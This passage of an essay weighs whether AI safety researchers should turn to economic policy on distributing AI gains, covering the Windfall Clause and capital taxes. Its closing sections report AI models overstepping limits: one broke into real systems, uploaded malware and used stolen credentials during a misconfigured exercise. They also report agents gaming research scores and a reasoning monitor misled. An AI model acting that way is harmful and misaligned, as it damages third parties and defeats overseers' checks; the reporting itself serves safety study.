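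Reactions to the paper show how a company's reputation affects the way people receive its proposals. Goldman (2026) reported that some critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, was just as suspicious of the company's motives. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was more favourable, arguing that OpenAI had gone further than any public body despite its self-interest. OpenAI had been candid about the risk that the gains could end up with a few firms like itself. But a university economist who proposed the same wealth fund would have got less publicity and probably less suspicion.

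OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake to the government would have been worth far more than the grants. It is unclear whether the offer still stands, or how firm it was. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) relays a newspaper report that Altman had rejected the idea in private. That account is second-hand and may be wrong, but nobody would have to rely on such reports if OpenAI had signed a commitment.

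### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework in June 2026. It sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment gets in the United States:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, top-up pay for people who have to take a worse-paid job, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for people who have used theirs up, rules and incentives to slow the loss of jobs |
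| Above any historical peak | Income support for years at a time, with new taxes and ownership schemes to pay for it |

The proposals get vaguer as they become more expensive for Anthropic. For the worst case, Anthropic (2026) mentions higher taxes on capital gains or consumption, levies on AI use, a sovereign wealth fund and shares for workers, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It also says it is willing to pay its fair share, but gives no figure. But economists don't agree on the right policies either, and a company that named a precise tax rate three years in advance might just be guessing.

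For the mildest case, Anthropic proposes letting the government's investment accounts for children, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. A public finance economist would ask who pays for the shares before asking anything about AI. The plan would transfer wealth to the public if the companies donated the shares, but if the government bought them, public money would go to the companies' existing owners. Anthropic was itself about to sell shares on the stock market.

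The framework has no named authors, but its sources are mostly economists and government agencies. Its 30 footnotes include Korinek's work with Suh, with Lockwood and with Joseph Stiglitz. An earlier set of Anthropic proposals drew on the company's Economic Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers, according to a summary by Eastgate Software. So Anthropic went directly to economists for ideas about distribution and didn't need its alignment researchers to introduce them.

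Commenting on drafts is another route to influence. Amodei thanks nine people by name, along with many Anthropic staff, for comments on drafts of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published alongside the framework. At least two of the nine have close ties to the safety community. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Nick Beckstead used to direct grants to work on AI risk. None of the nine is mainly known as an economist. The essay covers several subjects, so their comments may have had nothing to do with taxes. But the acknowledgements show that some safety people can see a draft from the head of a frontier developer before it is public, and suggest changes while they are still easy to make.

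Amodei writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. This commits him to very little, since Congress would have to pass the tax. Anthropic itself has pledged $350 million, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for fellowships (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Fortune (2026) found few details of how the research fund would work when the company announced it. The two pledges together equal a thousandth of what the Sanders fund would have available each year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because good research might improve a much larger programme, but the pledges are not themselves a way of sharing the gains. Anthropic also writes that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard.

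### Whose access it is

Economists now have much of the access that safety researchers might offer them. The January 2026 edition of the Index, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), has three lead authors, including McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff, another economist. Korinek is also at Anthropic. Anyone who wants a developer's usage data for a study of wages would do better to write to one of these economists than to an interpretability researcher, who may not be allowed to see customer records.

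AI researchers made some of this economic work possible. Alex Tamkin and Miles McCain, who co-wrote the Index, had earlier helped create Clio, Anthropic's tool for sorting large numbers of conversations by topic without analysts having to read each one. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, and the same method that can find a cluster of scammers can count how many people are asking for help with tax returns. Economists could then analyze the results. Building such tools suits safety researchers and doesn't require them to learn public finance, though they have already done most of this work.

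Most AI safety researchers have no special access to frontier AI companies. A doctoral student working on alignment sees the same published models as an economics student. Someone who works at Anthropic usually can't see OpenAI's records, even though both companies' customers are part of the same labour market. Anthropic's framework calls for laws that would make AI companies report how customers deploy their systems and what happens to the workforce. If such a law passed, government statisticians would know more about AI and jobs than any one company's staff, and personal contacts with those staff would matter much less.

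Access also depends on keeping the job. An Anthropic researcher who resigns to write independently about taxing AI companies loses access to internal data on their last day. Contacts last longer, but what they know goes out of date quickly. A researcher who stays keeps access to current data, but the employer has a say in what they can publish.

### What access costs

Employees of frontier developers usually own shares in them, which creates a conflict of interest when they advise on how much of the company to give away. Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $2 million in shares. A law that halved each owner's portion, as the Sanders bill would, could cost the researcher about $1 million. The researcher may analyse the law honestly, but a senator would be right to ask about the shares. KSL reported in early November that Anthropic's coming share sale could be the largest ever, so many of its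 staff had a lot at stake as this debate grew. The company's economists have the same conflict, and so may former employees who kept their shares.

A company can also decide not to publish. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team, partly because the company had become more reluctant to release findings on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of them, Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI, according to the magazine. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was the one putting AI into the world. METR (2025), a safety organisation, then announced that it had hired Cunningham as a senior economist, which gave it expertise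 it had lacked. He gave up access to OpenAI's data for more freedom to publish.

The risks for staff became more visible on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI called it a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

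It isn't clear from these statements who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and someone can break a rule while trying to do something useful. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its staff now know that they can lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. An employee who discovers that a large customer is quietly replacing 5,000 clerks would probably be more reluctant to tell an outside economist.

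### What insiders might win

The best reply to these objections is that insiders can win commitments that outsiders can't. An economist could have asked Anthropic for its unreleased test scores but couldn't have approved the request. McCandlish says the company itself began the process with METR earlier in the year, expecting progress to keep accelerating. Someone who leads safety work at a developer can propose such a review, argue for it against colleagues who worry about leaks, and make sure the reviewers get what they need. The same person could argue for a binding promise to give away part of the profits, similar to the earlier Windfall Clause proposal.

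Even a little influence could be worth a lot. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and an insider raises by one percentage point the chance that it irrevocably gives 5 per cent of its shares to the public. The gift would be worth $50 billion, so the insider's effort would be worth $500 million on average, more than both of Anthropic's pledges combined. It might take a few dozen conversations over a year, which the insider could have while still working on safety. But directors will listen to only so many requests, and one about profits may use up goodwill that the insider needed to ask for a safety test.

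It matters a great deal whether a company's promise to share its gains is irrevocable. A promise the company can rewrite is weakest when profits are largest, because that is when keeping it costs the most. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached the next safety level, it would define the level after that. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this requirement by the time it released a model at that next level in 2025. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy openly in 2024 and still set out the abilities that would trigger the higher level. OpenAI made a promise about distribution itself in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, though the non-profit kept about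 a quarter of the shares.

A voluntary gift can also leave the public worse off if it leads legislators to think they no longer need to act. A law taking half the shares of the same $1 trillion developer would be worth $500 billion to the public, ten times as much as the gift. If the gift lowers the chance of such a law by more than 10 percentage points, the public loses on average. An insider may know exactly what the directors would agree to without knowing whether the gift would lower the chance of Congress passing the law by 2 percentage points or 20.

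## Lack of economic and policy expertise

Most safety researchers have little of the economic knowledge needed to predict who would end up paying a tax on AI, or of the political knowledge needed to predict how a company's gift would affect a vote in Congress. The few detailed proposals from their community, or from people close to it, give some idea of how much this matters.

### What a proposal has to get right

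A plan for sharing the gains from AI can fail in at least six ways:

| What the plan must get right | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Incidence: who ends up bearing a tax or receiving a benefit after prices and wages adjust | A developer pays a tax on its AI bookkeeper and raises the price, so corner shops bear most of it |
| The response of investors and firms | A tax that starts at $200 million of revenue leads a developer with $300 million to split in two |
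| Capital leaving the country | A company builds its next data centre in Abu Dhabi instead of Ohio |
| Legal enforceability | A developer promises away its profits, and a judge won't make it pay |
| Administration | A benefits office can't tell whether a clerk lost her job to AI or to a recession |
| Political support | One Congress creates a yearly AI payment and the next one cancels it |

Incidence is the least intuitive of the six, because you can learn very little about who bears a tax from who is billed for it. In a competitive market, buyers bear a fraction *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a small tax. Here *s* is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, a tax of $1 an hour on AI bookkeeping costs buyers 75 cents and sellers 25 cents, whichever of them sends the money to the government.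 Human bookkeepers gain from the tax, although they are not named in the law, because their competitor now costs more. A monopolist, by contrast, has no reason to raise its price when its profits are taxed, because the price that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it.

### The Windfall Clause

The safety community's best-known distribution proposal is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out the details at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that signed would owe money according to its yearly profit as a share of world output, and the rates would rise in brackets like those of an income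 tax:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

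The sum would pay for a lot of medicine, but it comes to about $49 a year each if shared equally among ten billion people. Even a company earning a tenth of world output would owe only about $485 per person. The Clause could fund very good charities, but it couldn't replace many people's wages unless several companies triggered it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues also support taxes, and say they aren't very confident that companies should adopt the Clause at all.

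O'Keefe and colleagues spent much of their effort showing that an American company could legally sign such a promise. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must act in the company's interests. Courts there let them give to charity if the gift is reasonable, and use the tax code's limit on deductions, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a rough guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that although giving away half of a giant company's marginal profit sounds unreasonable, a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company worth $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

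*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost by assuming that a company has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting the payments at 10 per cent a year to 2019 gives $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in the same dollars, so the promise looked expensive but not unheard of. But the calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas a 10 per cent cost of capital means dividing by 1.1. This difference compounds over four decades, so the corrected cost is about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times the 2015 donation. The error probably doesn't undermine the legal argument, but an economist reading the draft might well have caught it.

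The argument also weakens as AI advances and a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance of a windfall were 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected cost would be over $21 billion, and directors would find it much harder to call the promise a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this and called the project time-sensitive.

### Loopholes and broken promises

In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), Leike, an alignment researcher, imagines a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid one year's payment under the contract. Its opponents would be relying on a contract drafted decades earlier for perhaps $10 million, a millionth of that sum. He looked for lopsided court cases and found McDonald's libel suit against two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 against several million, a ratio still below 1,000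 to 1. Leike admits that he made up the trillions. Under the illustrative brackets and the 2060 world economy, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. One reader replied that legal spending must have diminishing returns, since a case eventually depends on the evidence and the judge.

O'Keefe and colleagues had closed some of the obvious loopholes. The Clause would count the profits of all subsidiaries, wherever they earned them, so a signatory couldn't reduce what it owed by moving profits to Ireland. If it sold its best AI system to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would also count as profit, and shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than full value.

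*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by the law student John Bridge, describes a way around the second defence under English law. In his example, a shareholder privately believes that one of the company's business units has an 80 per cent chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to a second firm in exchange for that firm's shares, which the company then distributes to its own shareholders. The price is low because few people expect a windfall. If the windfall comes, the same shareholders own it and no contract covers it.

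The charity that was supposed to receive the money could sue, but Bridge doubts that it would get much. English courts award damages for a lost chance unless the chance was "remote speculation". Many judges would see a claim that a software firm was about to earn 1 per cent of world output that way. A court can instead order a company to keep its promise, but not if the promise was purely a gift, if the court considers damages sufficient, or if the order would break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. So breaking the promise may be cheaper than keeping it. If keeping it costs $100 billion, and breaking it costs $2 billion in legal fees with a 30 per cent chance of having to pay in full, a company that breaks it loses only $32 billion on average.

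Bridge suggests several fixes. The two sides could appoint experts in advance to value a lost windfall, or the charity could give something in return, so that the promise isn't a pure gift. The company could also promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of something that can't be bought elsewhere. He considers none of these foolproof, and says that he may be wrong and that an experienced barrister should check his work. He mainly worries about a company that gets out of its promise early, since a judge is unlikely to call the profits speculative once they exist.

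Larks argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the Clause could give a founder who cares about politics more reason to race to build AI first. A founder with a tenth of the shares would normally control a tenth of the profits, but under the Clause might control how half the profits are spent, as long as the spending counted as charity. One reader objected that the original plans put the money in a trust outside the company's control. Larks replied that management would have a lot of say in how the trust was set up, and suggested naming the recipients in advance. Larks also noted that the Clause's brackets apply to profit before tax, so the Clause and a heavy tax could together take more than 100 per cent of profit.

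A company might sign a windfall clause for the goodwill, which O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to gain from staff, customers and governments long before it has to pay anything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a game-theory model and finds that firms gain from joining in many scenarios. But no frontier developer is known to have signed, and Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust for the purpose. The closest thing in practice was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which the company has since removed.

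The Clause's best features came from the assumption that AI would be transformative. People who expected AI companies to stay the size of Apple would have had no reason to write a contract around 1 per cent of world output, or to hurry companies into signing while the promise was cheap. The legal sections needed a lawyer, and O'Keefe is one. Another of the six authors, Allan Dafoe, is a political scientist. None of the six worked as an economist, though Philip Trammell commented on the draft. They left the economic questions open, asking for experts in corporate finance and tax theory to improve the brackets, for microeconomists to check whether investors would favour companies that hadn't signed, and for somebody to find out whether workers would bear part of the cost. In a shorter version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that taxation might be better overall.

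### A tax on capital

Five years later, Trammell took on the tax question himself, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They argue that once robots can use the tools, nothing pushes the return down, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

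People's incomes would then depend on what they own, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help to build robots. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is combining imported machines with underused labour.

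Trammell and Patel's main proposed remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country. It has to be global because investors can move capital abroad. If one of two countries raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, or within a year if it is 100 per cent. Land can't be moved, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so a tax on them could raise no more than that. When he shared the essay, Patel admitted that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

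Economists objected within days. Tom Holden, whose reply Zvi collected with several others in *Dos Capital*, argued that what people consume matters more than what they own, so governments should tax consumption and leave investment alone. Compound interest supports his case. If someone saves a dollar for 20 years at 5 per cent, a 20 per cent tax on the yearly return reduces the final sum by about 17 per cent. If AI raises returns to 30 per cent, the same tax reduces it by 61 per cent. A tax that takes 20 per cent of whatever people spend takes 20 per cent in both cases, however long they save.

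On 3 January, five days after publication, Trammell and Patel added a passage "for the economists". They accept that in an economy where output grows in proportion to capital, a flat consumption tax causes no inefficiency if the revenue is paid out equally to everyone. They still want to tax capital, because the rich could put off spending until a friendlier government cut the consumption tax, and because taxing spending leaves the robots, and the power that comes with them, with the same owners.

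Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the essay jumps to the extreme case in which labour's share of income falls to zero. For that to happen, either people must have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital must grow faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if its return after depreciation stays above what savers demand, however much capital there is. But rapid progress raises depreciation by making old equipment obsolete sooner. Albrecht therefore thinks capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop. Workers would still earn wages, which a tax on capital would reduce.

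A textbook model with an elasticity of substitution of 1 gives an idea of the size of this effect. Savers insist on 4 per cent a year after tax and will supply any amount of capital at that rate, and machines lose 6 per cent of their value each year. Without a tax, a machine must earn 10 per cent. With a 50 per cent tax on the return after depreciation, it must earn 14 per cent, so investors build fewer machines and each worker produces less:

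| Labour's share of income | Long-run change in wages | Change in workers' income if they receive all the tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | −15% | −3% |
| 30% | −54% | −24% |

So the tax hurts workers more in the economy that AI has partly automated, even if the government gives them all the revenue. This result depends heavily on savers being so responsive. If much of the return on AI turns out to be monopoly profit, taxing it would hurt workers much less. And if labour's share does fall to zero, perhaps after twenty years in which the tax has hurt workers, there will be no wages left to protect, and people without capital will need the transfer to survive.

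Zvi, who writes mostly about AI risk, has a different objection to the essay. He accepts that inequality would grow without limit on its assumptions, but doubts that human property rights would survive among AIs that outperform people at everything. He also points out that in a world that rich, a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort if the government could still collect it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether inequality is bad in itself or only when it leaves people poor or powerless, a question that neither economics nor AI research can settle.

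Patel has interviewed many AI researchers and brought the scenario to a large audience, but the essay's economics clearly draws on Trammell's training. For example, Trammell and Patel support their claim about the past with a review of 2,419 published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and they explain why taxing inheritances would probably discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. Albrecht and Holden, who are also economists, quickly found the essay's weak points without having to settle when AGI will arrive.

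### Who controls the capital

In June 2026 Trammell returned to the subject with Anson Ho, a colleague at the research group Epoch AI, where Trammell is head of economics. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave aside how a government would raise the money and how much it would raise, and compare ways of handing it out. They rank the schemes by how much control people would get over the machines that produce their income:

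| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves |
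| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | They can physically switch it off |

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike, which is no use to people whom nobody needs to employ. Trammell and Ho know it sounds cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in vital infrastructure would be dangerous. They include it to show the extreme end of the scale. They also report the opposite view, that payments might continue without such a threat, because rich countries already support many pensioners and disabled people whose labour employers hardly want.

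Trammell and Ho's comparison rests on the old question in welfare economics of whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Someone with a basic income could buy shares with it, so the state needs a reason to hand out shares instead. They offer three reasons. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would rather have spent the money, from a few very rich people. And a large fund can invest in private companies that small investors can't.

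An economist could have drawn up this list for any kind of wealth, but the kill switches and the worry that voters may lose control of the state come from taking full automation seriously. Combining the two approaches helps to show, for example, that a state fund keeps receiving dividends when a developer moves abroad, while a government that relies on taxing the developer may lose the revenue that pays for a basic income. But Trammell and Ho leave out how the fund would get its shares and from whom, which a legislator would still need to know.

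### Judging another field

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made claims for vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both. They are also badly placed to notice their mistakes, because spotting a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, and because success in their own field makes them confident. Ballantyne mostly advises them to be less sure and to ask more questions.

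He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer, which are that the other field has no real experts, that the trespasser's own field already settles the matter, and that the trespasser's skills carry over. Safety researchers are tempted by all three. Byrnes's complaint that economics courses spoil people's thinking about AGI comes close to the first. A researcher who takes rapid AI progress as proof that wages will collapse relies on the second, because that conclusion also depends on how much capital there is and which jobs society reserves for people. The third is partly true, since someone good at finding flaws in an experiment can also find them in a contract. Leike, for example, didn't need tax theory to see that a company would hire lawyers.

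Economists also trespass on fields outside their expertise. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity depended on what AI would be able to do within ten years, which he had no special training to predict. Albrecht was more careful. He said he had no good intuition about what would happen across galaxies in a thousand years, and kept to the supply of capital. Ballantyne says that a lot of research belongs to more than one field. Many of the important questions here belong to both economics and AI, such as whether a tax on data centres would leave clerks better off in 2032, so an expert in one field who answers them alone is trespassing on the other.

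The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a position between staying within one's own field, as Ballantyne's argument might seem to require, and becoming a full expert in another. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with specialists without being able to do it. Collins had spent many years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions in writing, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins.

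Collins and Evans think people acquire this fluency through long conversation with specialists, and that reading papers isn't enough. A safety researcher could read every study in this section and still not know which results tax economists privately distrust. After a year of seminars with them, the researcher might immediately ask whether customers would end up paying a levy on AI companies, but still couldn't estimate how much of it they would pay. Similarly, an economist with interactional expertise in AI would know that a high score on a coding test doesn't mean a model can run a company's payroll for a month, even if the economist couldn't build a better test.

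Interactional expertise is easier to reach than retraining as an economist, and it would have been enough to improve the Windfall Clause. Before the brackets were published, a tax specialist could have advised on whether ordinary workers would bear part of the cost. The Windfall Clause raises that question, and knowing to ask it is a good part of interactional expertise, but the paper leaves it for later.

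### Expertise from a world of scarce labour

Safety researchers can reasonably reply that economists built their expertise on economies in which labour stayed scarce, so there may be no experts on an economy where it isn't. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes, says he has no idea whether a government would do better to tax wealth or consumption after AGI, because the usual argument for taxing consumption depends on assumptions that may no longer hold. He is right to worry about the numerical estimates, since economists can't measure how investors respond to a tax in an economy that has never existed.

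Some of public finance would lose most of its use if hardly anyone earned a wage. The modern theory of income tax is largely about a trade-off, in which higher taxes on earnings pay for more help to the poor but give people less reason to work. Without wages, that trade-off would disappear, and Trammell and Patel expect this to make redistribution easier. Tax credits that top up low pay would not reach people without jobs, and pension systems that depend on payroll taxes would need other funding.

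The reasoning about who bears a tax would still hold, because it requires only buyers and sellers who respond to prices. The buyers' share would still be *s*/(*s* + *d*), though the elasticities of supply (*s*) and demand (*d*) would have new values. Taxes on land would still do little harm but raise too little revenue, until land became much scarcer than it is now. A consumption tax at a constant rate would still treat people who spend now and people who spend later alike.

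Economists' knowledge of tax avoidance would probably matter more than it does today. In *The global allocation of extractive windfalls*, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) found that when commodity prices jumped, multinational mining and oil companies booked a significant share of the extra profit in low-tax countries where they extracted nothing. In a policy brief, they conclude that special windfall taxes can help but need strong safeguards against avoidance, and that a global minimum tax may not be enough. Avoidance could be even easier for AI developers, because the rights to a model, unlike a mine, can be moved quickly to another country.

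When nobody earns a wage, a tax on capital can't lower wages, but it can still slow growth, because growth then comes from reinvesting what the machines earn. The interest-rate formula from the discussion of forecasting, *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If machines return 20 per cent a year, *ρ* is 2 per cent and *γ* is 1, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. A 25 per cent tax on the return cuts what savers receive to 15 per cent, and growth to 13 per cent. After 20 years the economy is 58 per cent smaller than it would have been without the tax, but more than 11 times as large as when it started. Economists can calculate both figures, but voters have to decide which matters more.

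Even someone who is certain that labour will eventually be worthless needs ordinary tax economics for the years before that. Legislators would have to pass a tax on capital while most voters still live on their wages. If the tax reduced wages by 15 per cent, as in the textbook model, voters might well repeal it before it had supported anyone who lost their job to a machine.

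## Whether to move safety researchers or bring in economists

A good plan for taxing AI requires expertise in both AI and taxation. Safety researchers could leave their field and learn public finance, or they could stay and supply economists with scenarios, measurements and comments on drafts. The safety community could also use its money and contacts to recruit economists to work on the subject. The best choice depends largely on how much value remains in the alignment work that researchers would give up.

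### Alignment work that AI agents can do

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents part of an alignment researcher's job (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They picked ten failures that people already know how to measure, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents worked for up to two days and could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas.

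The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model gives honest answers 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests per failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another counts as 30 per cent overall, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives best scores of 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal instead of doing what the user wants), 82 per cent for deception and only 26 per cent for sycophancy. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

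Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200 and usually produced one idea. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the cost of the chips that trained the models.

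The method also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

A researcher who spends most of the week tuning training methods against an existing test is therefore doing work that agents can now do cheaply. But the agents need a test to work against, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the tests and refining the best methods. Somebody also has to check for cheating, which turned up in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly when agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If good tests and good methods complement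 each other, like the tasks in Korinek and Suh's model, cheaper methods make good tests more valuable. The remaining hours of a safety researcher's week could then be worth more than before, even though agents have taken over much of the old job.

AI models have been less successful at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, and kept 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, narrowly better than guessing. They estimate that experienced researchers would do so 77 per cent of the time, but that figure applies only to the clearest cases. Before discussing their ratings, the ten researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 per cent of the time. So the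 test measures how well a model matches human taste, which may be a poor guide to good research.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. They give this as a reason to automate, but it also means experienced people would be hard to spare until automation works for the parts of the job that are harder to measure. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that automating the research step by step could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

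### Failures that nobody had tested for

In 2026, Anthropic was reminded that its tests don't cover everything. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and in four incidents Claude models broke into real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

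Throughout the episode, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might be doing harm and mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its September assessment, Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to conceal anything. The incidents are therefore not evidence of an AI secretly working against its developer.

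They are still evidence against the idea that alignment has already turned out to be easy. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so an automated researcher had no score to improve. One new type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same false reasoning misled the monitor too, though other safeguards on Anthropic's released products would have blocked it.

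Anthropic has since built a test of this kind. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. This is a large improvement, though the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, so it is hard to predict how the next model will behave.

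These results make it more plausible that developers can reduce a failure with few resources once they can measure it. They provide much less evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure, or about models capable enough to hide what they are doing. A safety researcher who gave up alignment work at the end of 2026 would be relying on those problems proving manageable too.

### What three people would give up

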